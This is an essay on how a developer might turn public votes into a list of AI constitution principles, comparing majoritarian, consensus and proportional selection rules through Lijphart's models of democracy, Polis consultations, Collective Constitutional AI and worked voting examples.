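# Majoritarian, consensus and proportional democracy as models for selecting AI principles

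## Choosing AI principles from public votes

An AI constitution is a written list of principles that a developer uses to train or steer a language model, the software behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Typical principles are that the model should not deceive users or help with crimes. The developer's staff usually write the list, but a developer can also ask members of the public to propose principles and vote on them. This requires a procedure for turning the votes into a list of limited length. Political scientists have long compared such procedures in national government, and they distinguish majoritarian, consensus and proportional forms of democracy. Each form could serve as a model for selecting AI principles, though it is harder to say how well, because a list of principles differs from a parliament.

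The constitution takes effect through a training method called Constitutional AI. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup et al., 2026) describes two stages. In the first, the model learns from responses that it has revised against excerpts from the constitution. In the second, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward), the constitution replaces human ratings as the source of feedback, so responses that fit the principles better earn more reward. Methods that rely on human ratings alone leave the values unstated, but they still have to deal with disagreement. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha et al., 2026) points out that fitting a single reward score to raters who disagree already aggregates their preferences, through a hidden mechanism. With a constitution, the aggregation applies to principles instead of responses, and it produces a text that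 people can read and dispute. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that runs public consultations on AI, says it works with constitutions because written principles give the public a way to steer AI.

The public has so far had little say in choosing AI principles. According to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its model Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft followed with its own code of conduct on 14 September. Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company does not claim that its document comes from the governed. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports clear evidence that the major developers have explored democratic procedures, but no sign that they have meaningfully adopted them. Knowledge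 about selecting principles by public vote therefore comes from experiments and theory.

### From submissions to a list

One tool for such a vote is Polis, an open-source web application that governments, journalists and researchers have used since 2012. In *Polis*, Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe how it works. The organisers pose an open question. Participants answer in short statements, ideally with one opinion in each, and vote agree, disagree or pass on one another's statements, one at a time. They cannot reply to statements, so reply threads can't derail the discussion. The software stores the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, then groups participants whose rows are similar. It finds these opinion groups from the votes alone, without information about anyone's age, income or party.

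In 2015, close to 2,000 people, including taxi drivers, Uber drivers and passengers, took part in a consultation in Taiwan on whether and how Uber should operate there. Their votes split them into two opinion groups, one in favour of Uber and one against. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was already sufficiently regulated, but both strongly favoured requiring drivers to carry liability insurance. Votes like these show both where groups disagree and where they agree, and anyone drawing up a short list from them has to decide how much of each to include.

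Turning votes into a trained model takes several more steps, which *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) documents for an experiment in which Anthropic and CIP trained a model on principles from about 1,000 US adults. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) includes the invitation, which read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The organisers began with 21 seed statements of their own because participants in pilots without seeds had been confused and had proposed things outside the scope. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Moderators then removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which cut 1,127 submissions to 275. Some of the cuts were substantive. Moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of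 reporting anything, although the participant who wrote it was presumably expressing a view about how an AI should behave.

Next the organisers applied a selection rule, the procedure that turns the votes into the list of chosen statements. They set the list's length to match the 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution, mainly to lower the risk that training would fail. Before training began, they merged overlapping statements and reworded those that remained as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

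Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the selection rule, the merging and the rewording all leave researchers room for judgment. The selection rule still deserves separate treatment, because no rule can satisfy every participant when they want incompatible things, or more things than the list has room for. When merging or rewording statements, a careful moderator or editor can at least try to change nothing that participants would mind.

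### Why the selection rule is a political choice

Suppose that 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% agree with another. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022), in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, use this case to criticise the simplest list that Polis displays, which shows the statements with the most support. Every statement on it would come from the first set. Almost half of the participants would find nothing of theirs, and no one would have miscounted. A different rule, run on the same votes, could divide the list nearly evenly. Nothing in the votes themselves settles which of the two lists is the right one. (If everybody agreed about everything, the choice of rule would hardly matter. It matters in proportion to the disagreement.)

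Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) make the same point in general terms in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*. To write a selection algorithm, a designer must decide what makes an opinion worth selecting. The criterion could be popularity, acceptance on all sides, or the capacity to unsettle a debate. The choice affects which opinions are selected, but they observe that platforms typically do not make it transparent to participants, who then cannot tell what effect their votes will have.

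Experts describe the same process in opposite political terms. The law article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) characterises the collective constitutional process as "a kind of rule by the majority", whereas Huang and colleagues chose a score that rewards agreement across opinion groups, partly to guard against a tyranny of the majority. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because they address different issues. The law article is concerned that the chosen principles govern the model for everyone, including people who voted against them, which would be true under any selection rule as long as there is one list and one model. Huang and colleagues were concerned with how a statement gets onto the list. Neither "majority rule" nor "consensus" distinguishes between these issues. Beltoft and colleagues warn of a constitution whose makers have picked a subset of society's views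 and "called the selection consensus".

A developer could not avoid the choice by keeping every statement. Huang and colleagues mention the option of doing this and giving better-supported statements more weight in training, but someone would then have to choose the weights, which is much the same decision. Beltoft and colleagues propose that a constitution mark some provisions as contested and print minority versions beside the primary one. This is more promising because it keeps the losing side on record and makes a later change of mind easier. Someone must still decide which version is primary, though, and the model needs some way to answer users' questions while the provision remains contested.

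### Lijphart's question

Democracy is commonly defined as government by and for the people. In *Patterns of Democracy*, the political scientist Arend Lijphart (2012) observes that this definition leaves open who should govern, and whose interests the government should serve, when the people disagree.

Lijphart distinguishes majoritarian democracy, in which government follows the wishes of the majority, from consensus democracy, in which it follows the wishes of as many people as possible. He grants that majority rule is appealing because following the wishes of the many is closer to the democratic ideal than following the wishes of the few. Supporters of consensus democracy also accept that a majority should prevail over a minority, but they treat this as a minimum and try to make the majority behind each decision larger. They want broad participation in government and broad agreement on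 its policies.

A third answer is that each group should have influence in proportion to its size. Lijphart cites others who contrast this with majority rule, including Jürg Steiner (the principles of majority and proportionality) and G. Bingham Powell (majoritarian and proportional visions of democracy), but it is not one of his own two answers. He treats proportional representation as one of ten institutional features by which he compares countries, and classes it under consensus democracy.

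For countries, it makes sense to group consensus and proportional democracy together, because proportional elections bring many parties into parliament, and the parties then have to bargain until enough of them agree. For AI principles, the two models can produce different lists. A consensus list could consist of statements that people on all sides accept, while a proportional list could give each group its share of statements that only its own members like. Both lists depart from simple majority rule, but they might have no statements in common.

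### Participants as voters, statements as candidates

Comparing these answers on actual votes requires treating a consultation as an election. Participants are the voters, statements are the candidates, and each place on the list is a seat. This approach is standard in computational social choice, the mathematical study of voting procedures. In their paper on incomplete votes, Halpern and colleagues call selecting statements equivalent to electing a committee by approval votes, in which each person approves as many candidates as they like. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea directly to AI constitutions, with values as the candidates and the constitution as the winning subset.

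Each of *n* participants votes on *m* statements. Participant *i* approves a set of statements *A<sub>i</sub>*, and a selection rule takes all these sets and returns a list *W* of exactly *k* statements. Any committee-election rule of this form can also select principles, and every theorem about the rule still holds.

Even at this level the fit is imperfect, because Polis offers three votes and an approval ballot offers two. *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections* (2026) handles Polis data by counting support as approval and everything else as its absence, so a participant who detests a statement is recorded the same way as one who passed on it. That loss matters for any rule meant to protect people from principles they strongly oppose. Most votes on Polis are also normally missing. According to Halpern and colleagues, participants in the Taiwanese consultation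 on Uber submitted 197 statements, and the average participant voted on between ten and eleven of them, about 5%.

Some parts of democratic government have no obvious counterpart in a public consultation, which has no parties, no cabinet and no bargaining between elected representatives. Opinion groups emerge only when software analyses the votes, and they have no leaders, put up no candidates and cannot offer to drop one demand in return for another. This limits the comparison with parties, although Small and colleagues remark that a party is itself a sort of cluster across all the issues of the day. The winning statements do not form anything like a government either. Elected politicians negotiate and settle conflicts between their aims, whereas Huang and colleagues included each principle independently and left the trade-offs between them to the model. Much of what Lijphart means by consensus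 happens in cabinets and committees after the votes are in, so this gap is potentially serious for the consensus model in particular.

### An example with 100 participants

The rules can be compared exactly in a hypothetical consultation with 100 participants, 60 in group A and 40 in group B. They have submitted 15 statements for a list with five places. All members of A and no members of B approve the five A statements, while all members of B and no members of A approve the five B statements. The same 33 members of A and the same 22 members of B approve all five shared statements.

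| Kind of statement | Number of statements | Approvals for each in group A (60 people) | Approvals for each in group B (40 people) | Approvals for each overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A statements | 5 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B statements | 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Shared statements | 5 | 33 | 22 | 55 |

For example, A might want the model to protect free speech even when the speech is offensive, and B might want it to put the needs of marginalised communities first. The experiment by Huang and colleagues included seed statements similar to both. The numbers here are hypothetical, and the arithmetic does not depend on the wording of the statements.

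The table does not show that the same people approve all five shared statements. Adding a second or third to the list therefore does not increase the number of people who approve something on it. The other 27 members of A approve only A statements, and the other 18 members of B approve only B statements, so 45 people approve no shared statement.

The example is much tidier than real data. Everyone has voted on every statement, the groups are known in advance, and nobody in either group likes the other group's statements. These simplifications make the differences between rules easy to see, and probably larger than they would be in practice. They also reduce the number of lists to compare. Statements of the same kind have identical support, so lists differ only in how many statements of each kind they contain, and there are 21 ways to fill five places from three kinds.

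## Majority rule and selection by total approval

### The Westminster model

Political scientists usually explain majoritarian democracy by describing Britain. Lijphart (2012) uses "Westminster model" and "majoritarian model" interchangeably in his chapter *The Westminster Model of Democracy*, and treats the United Kingdom, New Zealand before 1996 and Barbados as the closest examples. Each district elects one member of parliament, and the candidate with the most votes wins, with or without a majority. This is the plurality method, called first past the post in Britain. Two large parties win most of the seats. The party with more than half the seats normally forms a cabinet on its own, and because its members of parliament vote together, it can count on parliament to pass its laws. The other large party goes into opposition and tries to replace it at the next election.

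Between elections, the British cabinet faces few constraints. An ordinary parliamentary majority can change even constitutional rules, and the courts have traditionally had no power to strike down Parliament's laws. Lijphart calls the British one-party cabinet the perfect embodiment of majority rule because it governs on behalf of a usually narrow majority and leaves a large minority out of power.

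The ruling party seldom has the support of more than half the voters. In 2005, the Labour party won 355 of the 646 seats in the British parliament with 35.2% of the vote. In New Zealand in 1978, the National party won 51 of 92 seats with 39.8% of the vote, although Labour won 40.4%. Lijphart borrows the term "manufactured majorities" for parliamentary majorities that the electoral system creates from pluralities, in which a party has more votes than any other but not more than half. He suggests that "pluralitarian" would describe Britain and New Zealand more accurately than "majoritarian".

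Selection by total approval counts how many participants approve each statement and takes the *k* statements with the most approvals. A statement can therefore be selected without majority approval. Suppose 100 participants fall into three groups, P with 40 members, Q with 35 and R with 25, and the members of each group approve only their group's own five statements. If *k* is 5, P's statements fill all five places with 40 approvals each, although 60 participants approve none of them.

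### How one group can fill the list

The block vote is the nearest equivalent among electoral systems. The ACE Project, an online reference on elections, defines it as first past the post in districts with several seats, where each voter has as many votes as there are seats. International IDEA's *Electoral system for national legislature* lists Mauritius as a current user, with three members for nearly every constituency. If just over half of a constituency's voters support the same three candidates, those candidates win all three seats. Jordan used the system in 1989 and Mongolia in 1992, and both replaced it because of unease about the results.

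In the example with groups A and B, total-approval selection does the same thing. The five A statements have 60 approvals each, more than any other statement, so they fill the list. All 60 members of A approve every selected statement, and all 40 members of B are unrepresented participants, meaning that they approve none.

The rule selects the list with the most total approvals, here 300, regardless of how those approvals are spread across participants. Replacing one A statement with a shared statement would lower the total to 295, so the rule keeps the original list. Yet the replacement would cut the number of unrepresented participants from 40 to 18, because 22 members of B approve the shared statement. Every member of A would still approve at least four of the five statements.

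A longer list would help B only a little. A list of ten would include the shared statements after the A statements, but the first B statement would rank eleventh. If A's members had submitted ten statements of their own, even the shared ones would not have made the list.

Total-approval selection closely resembles the block vote, except that an approval ballot does not limit the number of votes. The 33 members of A who like the shared statements approve ten statements each. Under the block vote they would have only five votes, and would have to decide which statements they wanted most. If they chose the A statements, A would win every place, as before. If they and the 22 sympathetic members of B all chose the shared statements, those would win every place with 55 votes each, against 27 for each A statement and 18 for each B statement. Total-approval selection does not require participants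 to make that choice, so it counts a principle that someone merely accepts the same as the one they care about most.

Total-approval selection is in one respect more majoritarian than the Westminster system. Britain has hundreds of districts, and a party with little national support can win seats where its supporters live close together. A public consultation normally has a single electorate for the whole list. Lijphart notes that under plurality rules, results become less proportional as each district elects more members, which is why Barbados's former two-member districts tended to make its results more lopsided. Choosing 95 principles with one electorate is like electing 95 members from one district, far more than any district elected in his three countries.

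### Rankings and the Habermas Machine

Participants could rank the statements instead of approving them, but ranking rules can be majoritarian too. The Habermas Machine uses one such rule. It is a system of language models from Google DeepMind that writes statements on behalf of small groups of people who disagree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with more than 5,000 people in the UK, mostly in groups of about five (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

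Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many candidate group statements from these opinions, a second predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system does this four times, each time reducing 16 drafts to one. The members themselves then rank the four remaining statements, and the same rule picks the winner. The members critique the winning statement, the system drafts revised statements in response, and the members vote again.

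The voting rule is the Schulze rule, which compares every pair of statements by counting how many people rank each above the other. A statement that beats all the others wins. If none does, the rule compares chains of victories, and the statement with the strongest chains wins.

Chooi and colleagues call this rule "inherently majoritarian" and cite two properties as evidence. Condorcet consistency requires that a statement win if a majority prefers it to each of its rivals in head-to-head contests. The mutual majority criterion requires that if more than half of the voters rank every statement in some set above every statement outside it, the winner must come from that set.

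Both properties let a slight majority override a minority, however strongly the minority objects. Suppose three people in a group of five rank statement X first and statement Y a close second, while the other two rank Y first and X last. X beats every other statement by three votes to two, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose it, even though everyone ranks Y first or second. Now suppose the three disagree about whether X or Z is best but rank both above everything else. The mutual majority criterion then guarantees that X or Z will win, and the other two people can only influence which one.

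Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze rule for a different property, independence of clones, which prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote. Chooi and colleagues argue that this property can lead to worse outcomes. In their example, a language model produces 99 neutral statements that voters consider interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insulting statement, it wins, because the 99 neutral statements together count as one.

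Yet minorities did influence the statements that the Habermas Machine produced. Tessler and colleagues divided each group into a majority and a minority by whether members agreed or disagreed with a position on the question. They used a text encoder to convert every opinion and group statement into numbers, then placed each on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then estimated the mix of majority and minority opinion that best accounted for the group statement's place on that line. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised statements, more than in proportion.

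As participants changed their positions, the majority side grew in 29 to 32% of rounds and the minority side in 20 to 26%. Outside raters judged that the machine's statements captured the majority's view better than human mediators' statements did, but their ratings of whether the statements included the minority's view did not differ significantly between the two.

Chooi and colleagues reply that the influence of minorities is an empirical finding that holds only on average. An average weight of 0.36 could include groups in which the minority had almost no influence, and nothing in the voting rule prevents this. They want a guarantee for every group and propose the proportional veto core, which lets a minority block statements in proportion to its size.

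The reply seems right to me as far as the rule is concerned, but the finding still needs explaining.

The most likely explanation is how the drafts were written. The language model based its drafts on everyone's opinions and revised them in response to critiques, so most of the drafts that reached a vote were probably already compromises. A majoritarian rule does little harm when all the options are compromises. But in a consultation on AI principles, participants usually vote on statements that other participants wrote to express their own views, and no one revises them before the vote to win over the other side.

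### The case for majority rule

The simplest argument for majority rule is that it counts everyone equally. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always responds when a voter changes their mind. A two-thirds requirement doesn't treat both options alike, because it favours whichever one wins by default. May's proof doesn't cover choosing five statements from fifteen. Many rules for doing that, including proportional ones, treat all participants and all statements alike, so equality alone is no reason to prefer total approval.

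Majority rule is also decisive. A Westminster cabinet can act without bargaining with other parties, although whether such governments perform better is an empirical question. Selection by total approval always produces a full list once ties are broken, which is an advantage for a developer who needs a list of a certain length. It also does not require software that sorts participants into opinion groups.

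Accountability carries over less well. Under the Westminster model, voters know which party made the decisions and can remove it from office. No party is responsible for a list of principles, and voters may never get to vote on it again. Anyone with the voting data can still add up the approvals and see why a statement made the list or missed it, which is harder with a more complicated rule.

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it makes an unfavourable outcome easiest to overturn. Supermajority rules, which require more than a simple majority for any change, protect only minorities that favour the status quo and make it harder for other minorities to get the changes they need.

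In a hypothetical legislature of eight members, two factions have three members each and a third has two. Under majority rule, a proposal needs five votes. Any two factions can supply them, so the smallest faction has as much bargaining power as the others. If the requirement rises to six votes, the two larger factions can still pass proposals together, but neither can do so with only the smallest faction's support. The higher threshold, which seems to protect minorities, therefore leaves the smallest faction with no bargaining power.

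Majority rule protects minorities because it is unstable. Majority preferences can run in a circle, with one option beating a second, the second beating a third, and the third beating the first. An excluded faction can therefore break up the ruling coalition by offering one of its members a better deal. Governing parties know this, so they have a reason to treat outsiders well while the coalition still holds.

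In their essay *When Should the Majority Rule?*, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt support part of this case. They observe that supermajority rules such as the US Senate filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills, protect the interests of legislative minorities but arguably not their rights. They still consider some constraints on majorities essential, and want them to be few and robust.

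### Shifting coalitions and a single vote

McGann defends majority votes in a legislature, which voters could well elect by proportional representation. First past the post and the block vote are different institutions. The argument therefore supports total-approval selection only if participants in a consultation can regroup much as legislators can.

The consultation with groups P, Q and R shows what those opportunities are worth. Suppose that its participants could vote on whole lists, again and again, and that each wanted as many of their own group's statements as possible. The list of five P statements would lose at once to a list with three Q statements and two R statements, by 60 votes to 40. The voting could then continue in a circle:

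| New list | List it defeats | Groups in favour | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 P and 3 R | 3 Q and 2 R | P and R | 65 to 35 |
| 3 P and 2 Q | 2 P and 3 R | P and Q | 75 to 25 |
| 3 Q and 2 R | 3 P and 2 Q | Q and R | 60 to 40 |

Each group loses its place on the list at one point in the cycle and regains it at the next vote, which is the protection McGann describes. Total-approval selection lacks this protection because it counts the approvals only once. It returns five P statements, although 60 of the 100 participants would have voted to replace them. Participants also could not have arranged a better list in advance, since they cannot bargain.

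Repeating the consultation would help only if the majority could change. In the example with A and B, the 60 members of A form a majority by themselves, so they don't need B's support and would choose the same list every time. Lijphart (2012), in *The Consensus Model of Democracy*, describes how the Unionist party in Northern Ireland, which represented the Protestant majority, won every election and formed every government from 1921 to 1972. Because hardly anyone changed sides, regular elections did little good for the Catholic minority.

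Lijphart grants that majoritarians have two good answers to the charge that they exclude minorities. Today's losers may win next time, or the two sides may want such similar things that the losers still do tolerably well. The first answer does not apply when there is only one round of selection. The second could apply to a consultation whose participants agree about most of what an AI system should do.

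How much harm total-approval selection does depends heavily on whether the same people keep winning. On McGann's argument, a different majority can form behind each statement, even in one round. Suppose that each of the five selected statements has 60% approval, as in the example, but that each person's approval of one is independent of their approval of the others. The chance that a participant approves none of the five is then 0.4^5, or about 1%, so the rule would leave roughly one participant in 100 unrepresented, rather than 40 in 100.

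McGann's criticism of supermajorities applies to AI principles better than the defence of majorities does. If a developer accepted only statements with two-thirds approval, none of the fifteen statements in the example would qualify, and the developer's existing principles would presumably stay in force. The stricter rule would then benefit a minority, the developer's own staff. This is a good reason to be wary of high approval thresholds, but not of proportional selection, which has no such threshold and fills all five places from the participants' statements.

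## What Lijphart meant by consensus democracy

Lijphart uses "consensus" for democracies in which many parties share power. A simple majority in parliament can usually still pass a law, so the term doesn't mean that nearly everyone must agree. On Polis, "consensus" describes statements that every opinion group supports. A rule for selecting AI principles can return very different lists depending on which meaning it follows.

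Lijphart draws on the economist Sir Arthur Lewis to argue for shared power. For Lewis, the primary meaning of democracy is that everyone affected by a decision should have a chance to take part in making it, directly or through representatives. Its secondary meaning is that the majority should prevail. If the winners make every decision and the losers can only criticise, majority rule has replaced participation by everyone affected.

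### Ten contrasts in two groups

Lijphart compares countries on ten features, each of which can take a majoritarian form, a consensus form or anything in between. The features fall into two groups of five, although one would expect all ten to occur together because they follow from the same pair of principles. He calls one group the executives-parties dimension, and it covers cabinets, parties, elections and interest groups. Switzerland and Belgium, his main national examples of consensus democracy, have the consensus form of all five features in this group.

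| Feature | Majoritarian form | Consensus form | Switzerland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | One party with a majority | Broad coalition | Four main parties share seven seats | Coalitions of four to six parties since 1980 |
| Cabinet and parliament | Cabinet dominates | Balance of power | Parliament cannot dismiss the cabinet, which need not resign after losing a vote | Cabinets lasted about three years on average from 1980 to 2010 |
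| Party system | Two parties | Several parties | Four large parties | About a dozen parties in parliament |
| Elections | Disproportional | Proportional | Proportional for the lower house | Proportional for the lower house |
| Interest groups | Free-for-all competition | Coordinated bargaining | Strong national associations | Cooperation between government, employers and unions since 1944 |

The other group is the federal-unitary dimension, where both countries have exceptions.

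| Feature | Majoritarian form | Consensus form | Switzerland | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions | Centralised government | Federal, decentralised government | 20 cantons and six half-cantons | Federal since 1993 |
| Chambers of parliament | One | Two, equally strong but differently composed | Two with equal powers | A weak Senate |
| Constitution | A simple majority can amend it | Only a special majority can amend it | Amendments need a majority of voters and majorities in most cantons | Amendments need two-thirds of both chambers |
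| Judicial review | Parliament has the final word on its own laws | A court can review them | None | Since 1984 |
| Central bank | Depends on the cabinet | Independent | Very independent | Weak until the early 1990s |

Power is not always shared in proportion to numbers. From 1959 to 2003, the Swiss parties divided the seven cabinet seats by a "magic formula" of 2:2:2:1, which roughly matched their strength in parliament. Belgium's constitution, by contrast, requires equal numbers of French-speaking and Dutch-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister, although French speakers are the minority.

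Theorists of federalism can explain why most of the federal-unitary features occur together. A federal state guarantees its regions certain powers. To make the guarantee credible, it needs a constitution that the central government cannot change alone, a court to settle disputes, and a chamber in which the regions are strongly represented. But this doesn't explain why independent central banks accompany federalism, or why these features vary separately from cabinets and parties.

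Lijphart finds a better explanation in the work of Robert Goodin, who distinguishes two ways of spreading power. People can hold it jointly, as when ministers from several parties sit in one cabinet, negotiate face to face and share responsibility for the result. Separate institutions can also each hold part of it, as when a law needs the consent of two chambers and a court can overturn it. Lijphart considers "joint power" and "divided power" more accurate names for his two dimensions, but keeps the old ones because they are easier to remember. Goodin's names are also more useful for a consultation, which has neither an executive nor a federation.

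### Thirty-six countries on a map

Lijphart scored 36 democracies on the ten features, averaging each country's results over the part of 1945 to 2010 for which it qualified. He put the features on a common scale, averaged the five in each group, and rescaled the averages so that one unit is one standard deviation. Each country's two scores are its coordinates on a map. In this selection, positive scores are on the consensus side and negative scores are on the majoritarian side.

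| Country | Joint power | Divided power |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| Belgium | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Finland | 1.58 | −0.83 |
| Israel | 1.53 | −0.90 |
| United States | −0.67 | 2.25 |
| Canada | −1.00 | 1.73 |
| United Kingdom | −1.09 | −1.06 |

A single scale would not describe Canada well, because it has two main parties and strong one-party cabinets, much like Britain, but also powerful provinces and courts. Across the 36 countries, the average absolute correlation between features is 0.66 within the joint-power group and 0.47 within the divided-power group. Only one of the 25 correlations between features from different groups is statistically significant.

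Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this pattern. In *Rethinking Consensus vs. Majoritarian Democracy*, Coppedge (2018) replaced Lijphart's indicators with similar ones, mostly from Varieties of Democracy, a large international data project. He found three or four dimensions, which changed with the sample of countries, and could reproduce Lijphart's two only with Lijphart's own data. Bernauer and Vatter, in *Power concentration and power diffusion*, cite a study by Susumu Shikano, who repeatedly drew random samples from the data and concluded that the data were not robust enough to establish two dimensions.

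Taagepera offers some clues to the reason in *Arend Lijphart's Dimensions of Democracy* (2003). In his 1999 edition, Lijphart measured the cabinet's dominance over parliament by how long cabinets last, but he adjusted the figures for 11 of the 36 countries. For example, he cut Switzerland's from 8.6 years to one and raised France's from 2.5 to 5.5. Taagepera also reports that the correlations among the features of the divided-power dimension almost disappear without Australia, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States.

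This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rate countries as more or less consensual. It matters less to someone designing a consultation, who can adopt proportional selection without the other features that tend to accompany proportional elections in Europe. The designer needs to know what each feature does, and that depends little on the number of dimensions.

### Majority votes in a consensus democracy

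McGann, who defends majority rule as the best protection for minorities, also thinks consensus democracy is a form of majority rule. In *The calculus of consensus democracy* (2013), McGann and Latner describe consensus democracy as the simplest form of democracy, which they call "PR-majority rule", in which voters elect a parliament by proportional representation (PR) and the parliament decides by majority vote. They reject the idea that its defining feature is mutual vetoes, which let each group block decisions it dislikes. They expect PR-majority rule to be especially flexible, because no one outside the majority can hold up a change.

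Suppose groups P, Q and R hold 40, 35 and 25 seats in a 100-member parliament elected by proportional representation. Q and R could pass a law by 60 votes to 40 even if all of P, the largest group, opposed it, because P would have no veto. That vote would be consistent with consensus democracy as McGann and Latner understand it.

An earlier version of the argument, *Consensus Without Veto-Players*, goes further and describes many of the countries usually called consensual as among the world's purest examples of majority rule, with virtually no constitutional checks. Lijphart's scores partly support this. Of the 19 countries on the consensus side of the joint-power dimension, 12 are on the majoritarian side of the divided-power dimension, including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. (A negative score means weaker checks than average, which is not the same as none.)

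Lijphart's two main examples, Switzerland and Belgium, fit the description less well. Small Swiss cantons with less than 20% of the population can together veto a constitutional amendment. Belgian laws on the powers of the language communities need a two-thirds majority overall, plus a majority of the French-speaking members and a majority of the Dutch-speaking members in each chamber. Ordinary laws are not subject to these vetoes, but the vetoes protect the arrangements that each minority cares about most.

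PR-majority rule also offers little to a minority that faces a permanent majority. If group A always outnumbered group B, proportional representation would give B seats in parliament but no influence. This is presumably why British governments did not rely on proportional representation alone in Northern Ireland. According to Lijphart, they insisted on it for most elections there, and also made a broad coalition of Protestants and Catholics a condition for restoring self-government.

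Political scientists use the proportional ideal in a weaker and a stronger sense. *Combining proportional and majoritarian democracy* (Ganghof 2016) distinguishes a "commonsensical" version, which is proportional representation plus majority votes in the legislature, from Powell's more demanding vision, in which parties also have proportional influence on legislation. McGann and Latner mean the weaker version. Lijphart's broad coalitions are closer to the stronger one, since a party in the cabinet has at least some say in what the government does.

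### Agreement on a single statement

Polis measures consensus separately for each statement. Huang and colleagues used a score called group-informed consensus, which is high when a large share of every opinion group approves of the statement. In the example with A and B, 55% of each group approves of each shared statement, so the shared statements score higher than an A statement, which no one in B approves of.

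In the consultation with P, Q and R, each group approves only its own statements, so no statement would count as a consensus statement. A parliament elected by the same people could still work as a consensus democracy. P and Q might form a coalition and adopt some of each group's demands, although neither liked the other's. A vote on separate statements cannot record that kind of agreement, because politicians reach it by accepting a package.

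The difference is easy to miss because Lijphart defines consensus loosely. He aims to make majorities as large as possible. If that aim were applied literally to single statements, it would favour selecting them by total approval, which would fill the list with A statements and turn his definition of consensus into a majoritarian rule.

In a 2005 article, which Bernauer and Vatter summarise, Ganghof objects that Lijphart never makes clear what he means by a majority. It could be a majority of voters, of seats in parliament, or of the people whose parties are in government. Because British parliamentary majorities are usually manufactured from a minority of votes, a proportional system can be more faithful to majority rule than the Westminster model is. Ganghof has since called both of Lijphart's models majoritarian.

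The objection seems decisive against using "as many people as possible" as a rule for choosing lists of principles. A designer has to specify what to maximize, such as the approvals for each statement, the number of people who approve at least one statement on the list, or the support in the least favourable group. Each choice leads to a different rule, and each rule arguably fits Lijphart's wording.

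### Joint and divided power in a consultation

There is no agreed method for positioning selection rules on Lijphart's two dimensions, so this comparison is an analogy. Total-approval selection belongs at the majoritarian end of both, because one group can fill every place without anyone else's consent.

Proportional selection moves a consultation only part of the way towards joint power. It resembles proportional elections because several groups can win places on one list. After an election, however, the parties in a parliament have to make decisions together. A proportional list contains one group's statements beside another's, and neither group has to accept or even read what the other wanted. To get closer to Goodin's joint power, a developer could invite participants from each opinion group, in proportion to its size, to negotiate the final wording. The Habermas Machine has an element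 of this, since members' critiques shape a statement that the whole group then votes on.

Rules that favor agreement across groups are closer to divided power. Max-min agreement, for instance, ranks each statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least, so strong support elsewhere cannot make up for one group's rejection. Belgium's requirement for separate majorities of French and Dutch speakers follows the same principle, and Lijphart lists it under constitutional rigidity, a divided-power feature. The resemblance is imperfect because a ranking sets no minimum approval rate, so a statement with little support in one group can still be selected if the alternatives rank lower. Even so, the rules that Polis users would associate with consensus resemble the vetoes that McGann and Latner consider inessential to consensus democracy.

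A developer could also divide power over a list of principles in other ways. It could let an independent board reject principles that violate basic rights, much as a constitutional court does. It could require more than a simple majority to remove a principle later. Or it could ask a second body to approve the list, like an upper house. Lijphart says an upper house gives minorities meaningful representation only if it is elected on a different basis from the lower house and has real power. Belgium's Senate meets neither condition. By the same reasoning, a second vote on the list by similar participants under the same rule would achieve nothing.

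A consultation already divides some power, though not to protect minorities. In the experiment by Anthropic and CIP, moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity", and no participant could override them. This veto protected the developer's view of what the model could do. It would have worked the same way against a statement from a small group, although it might look like a check on the majority in a list of national institutions.

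### What a designer can set

Taagepera mainly criticizes the use of Lijphart's findings as a guide to reform. The divided-power features are inputs, because a legislature can directly establish a federal system or a constitutional court. Most joint-power features, such as the number of large parties and how long coalitions last, are outputs. They result from the electoral rules and many other factors, so a legislature can't set them by law.

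Several of the joint-power features also depend on the effective number of parties, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared seat shares. Squaring gives large parties more weight than small ones. A parliament with two equal parties has an effective number of 2, and the parliament of P, Q and R, with 40, 35 and 25 seats, has 1/(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25²), or about 2.9. Taagepera finds that a cabinet's average life in years is close to 39 divided by the square of this number, which would be almost ten years in the first parliament and between four and five in the second. Lijphart's measures of parties, cabinets and cabinet dominance therefore partly measure the same thing.

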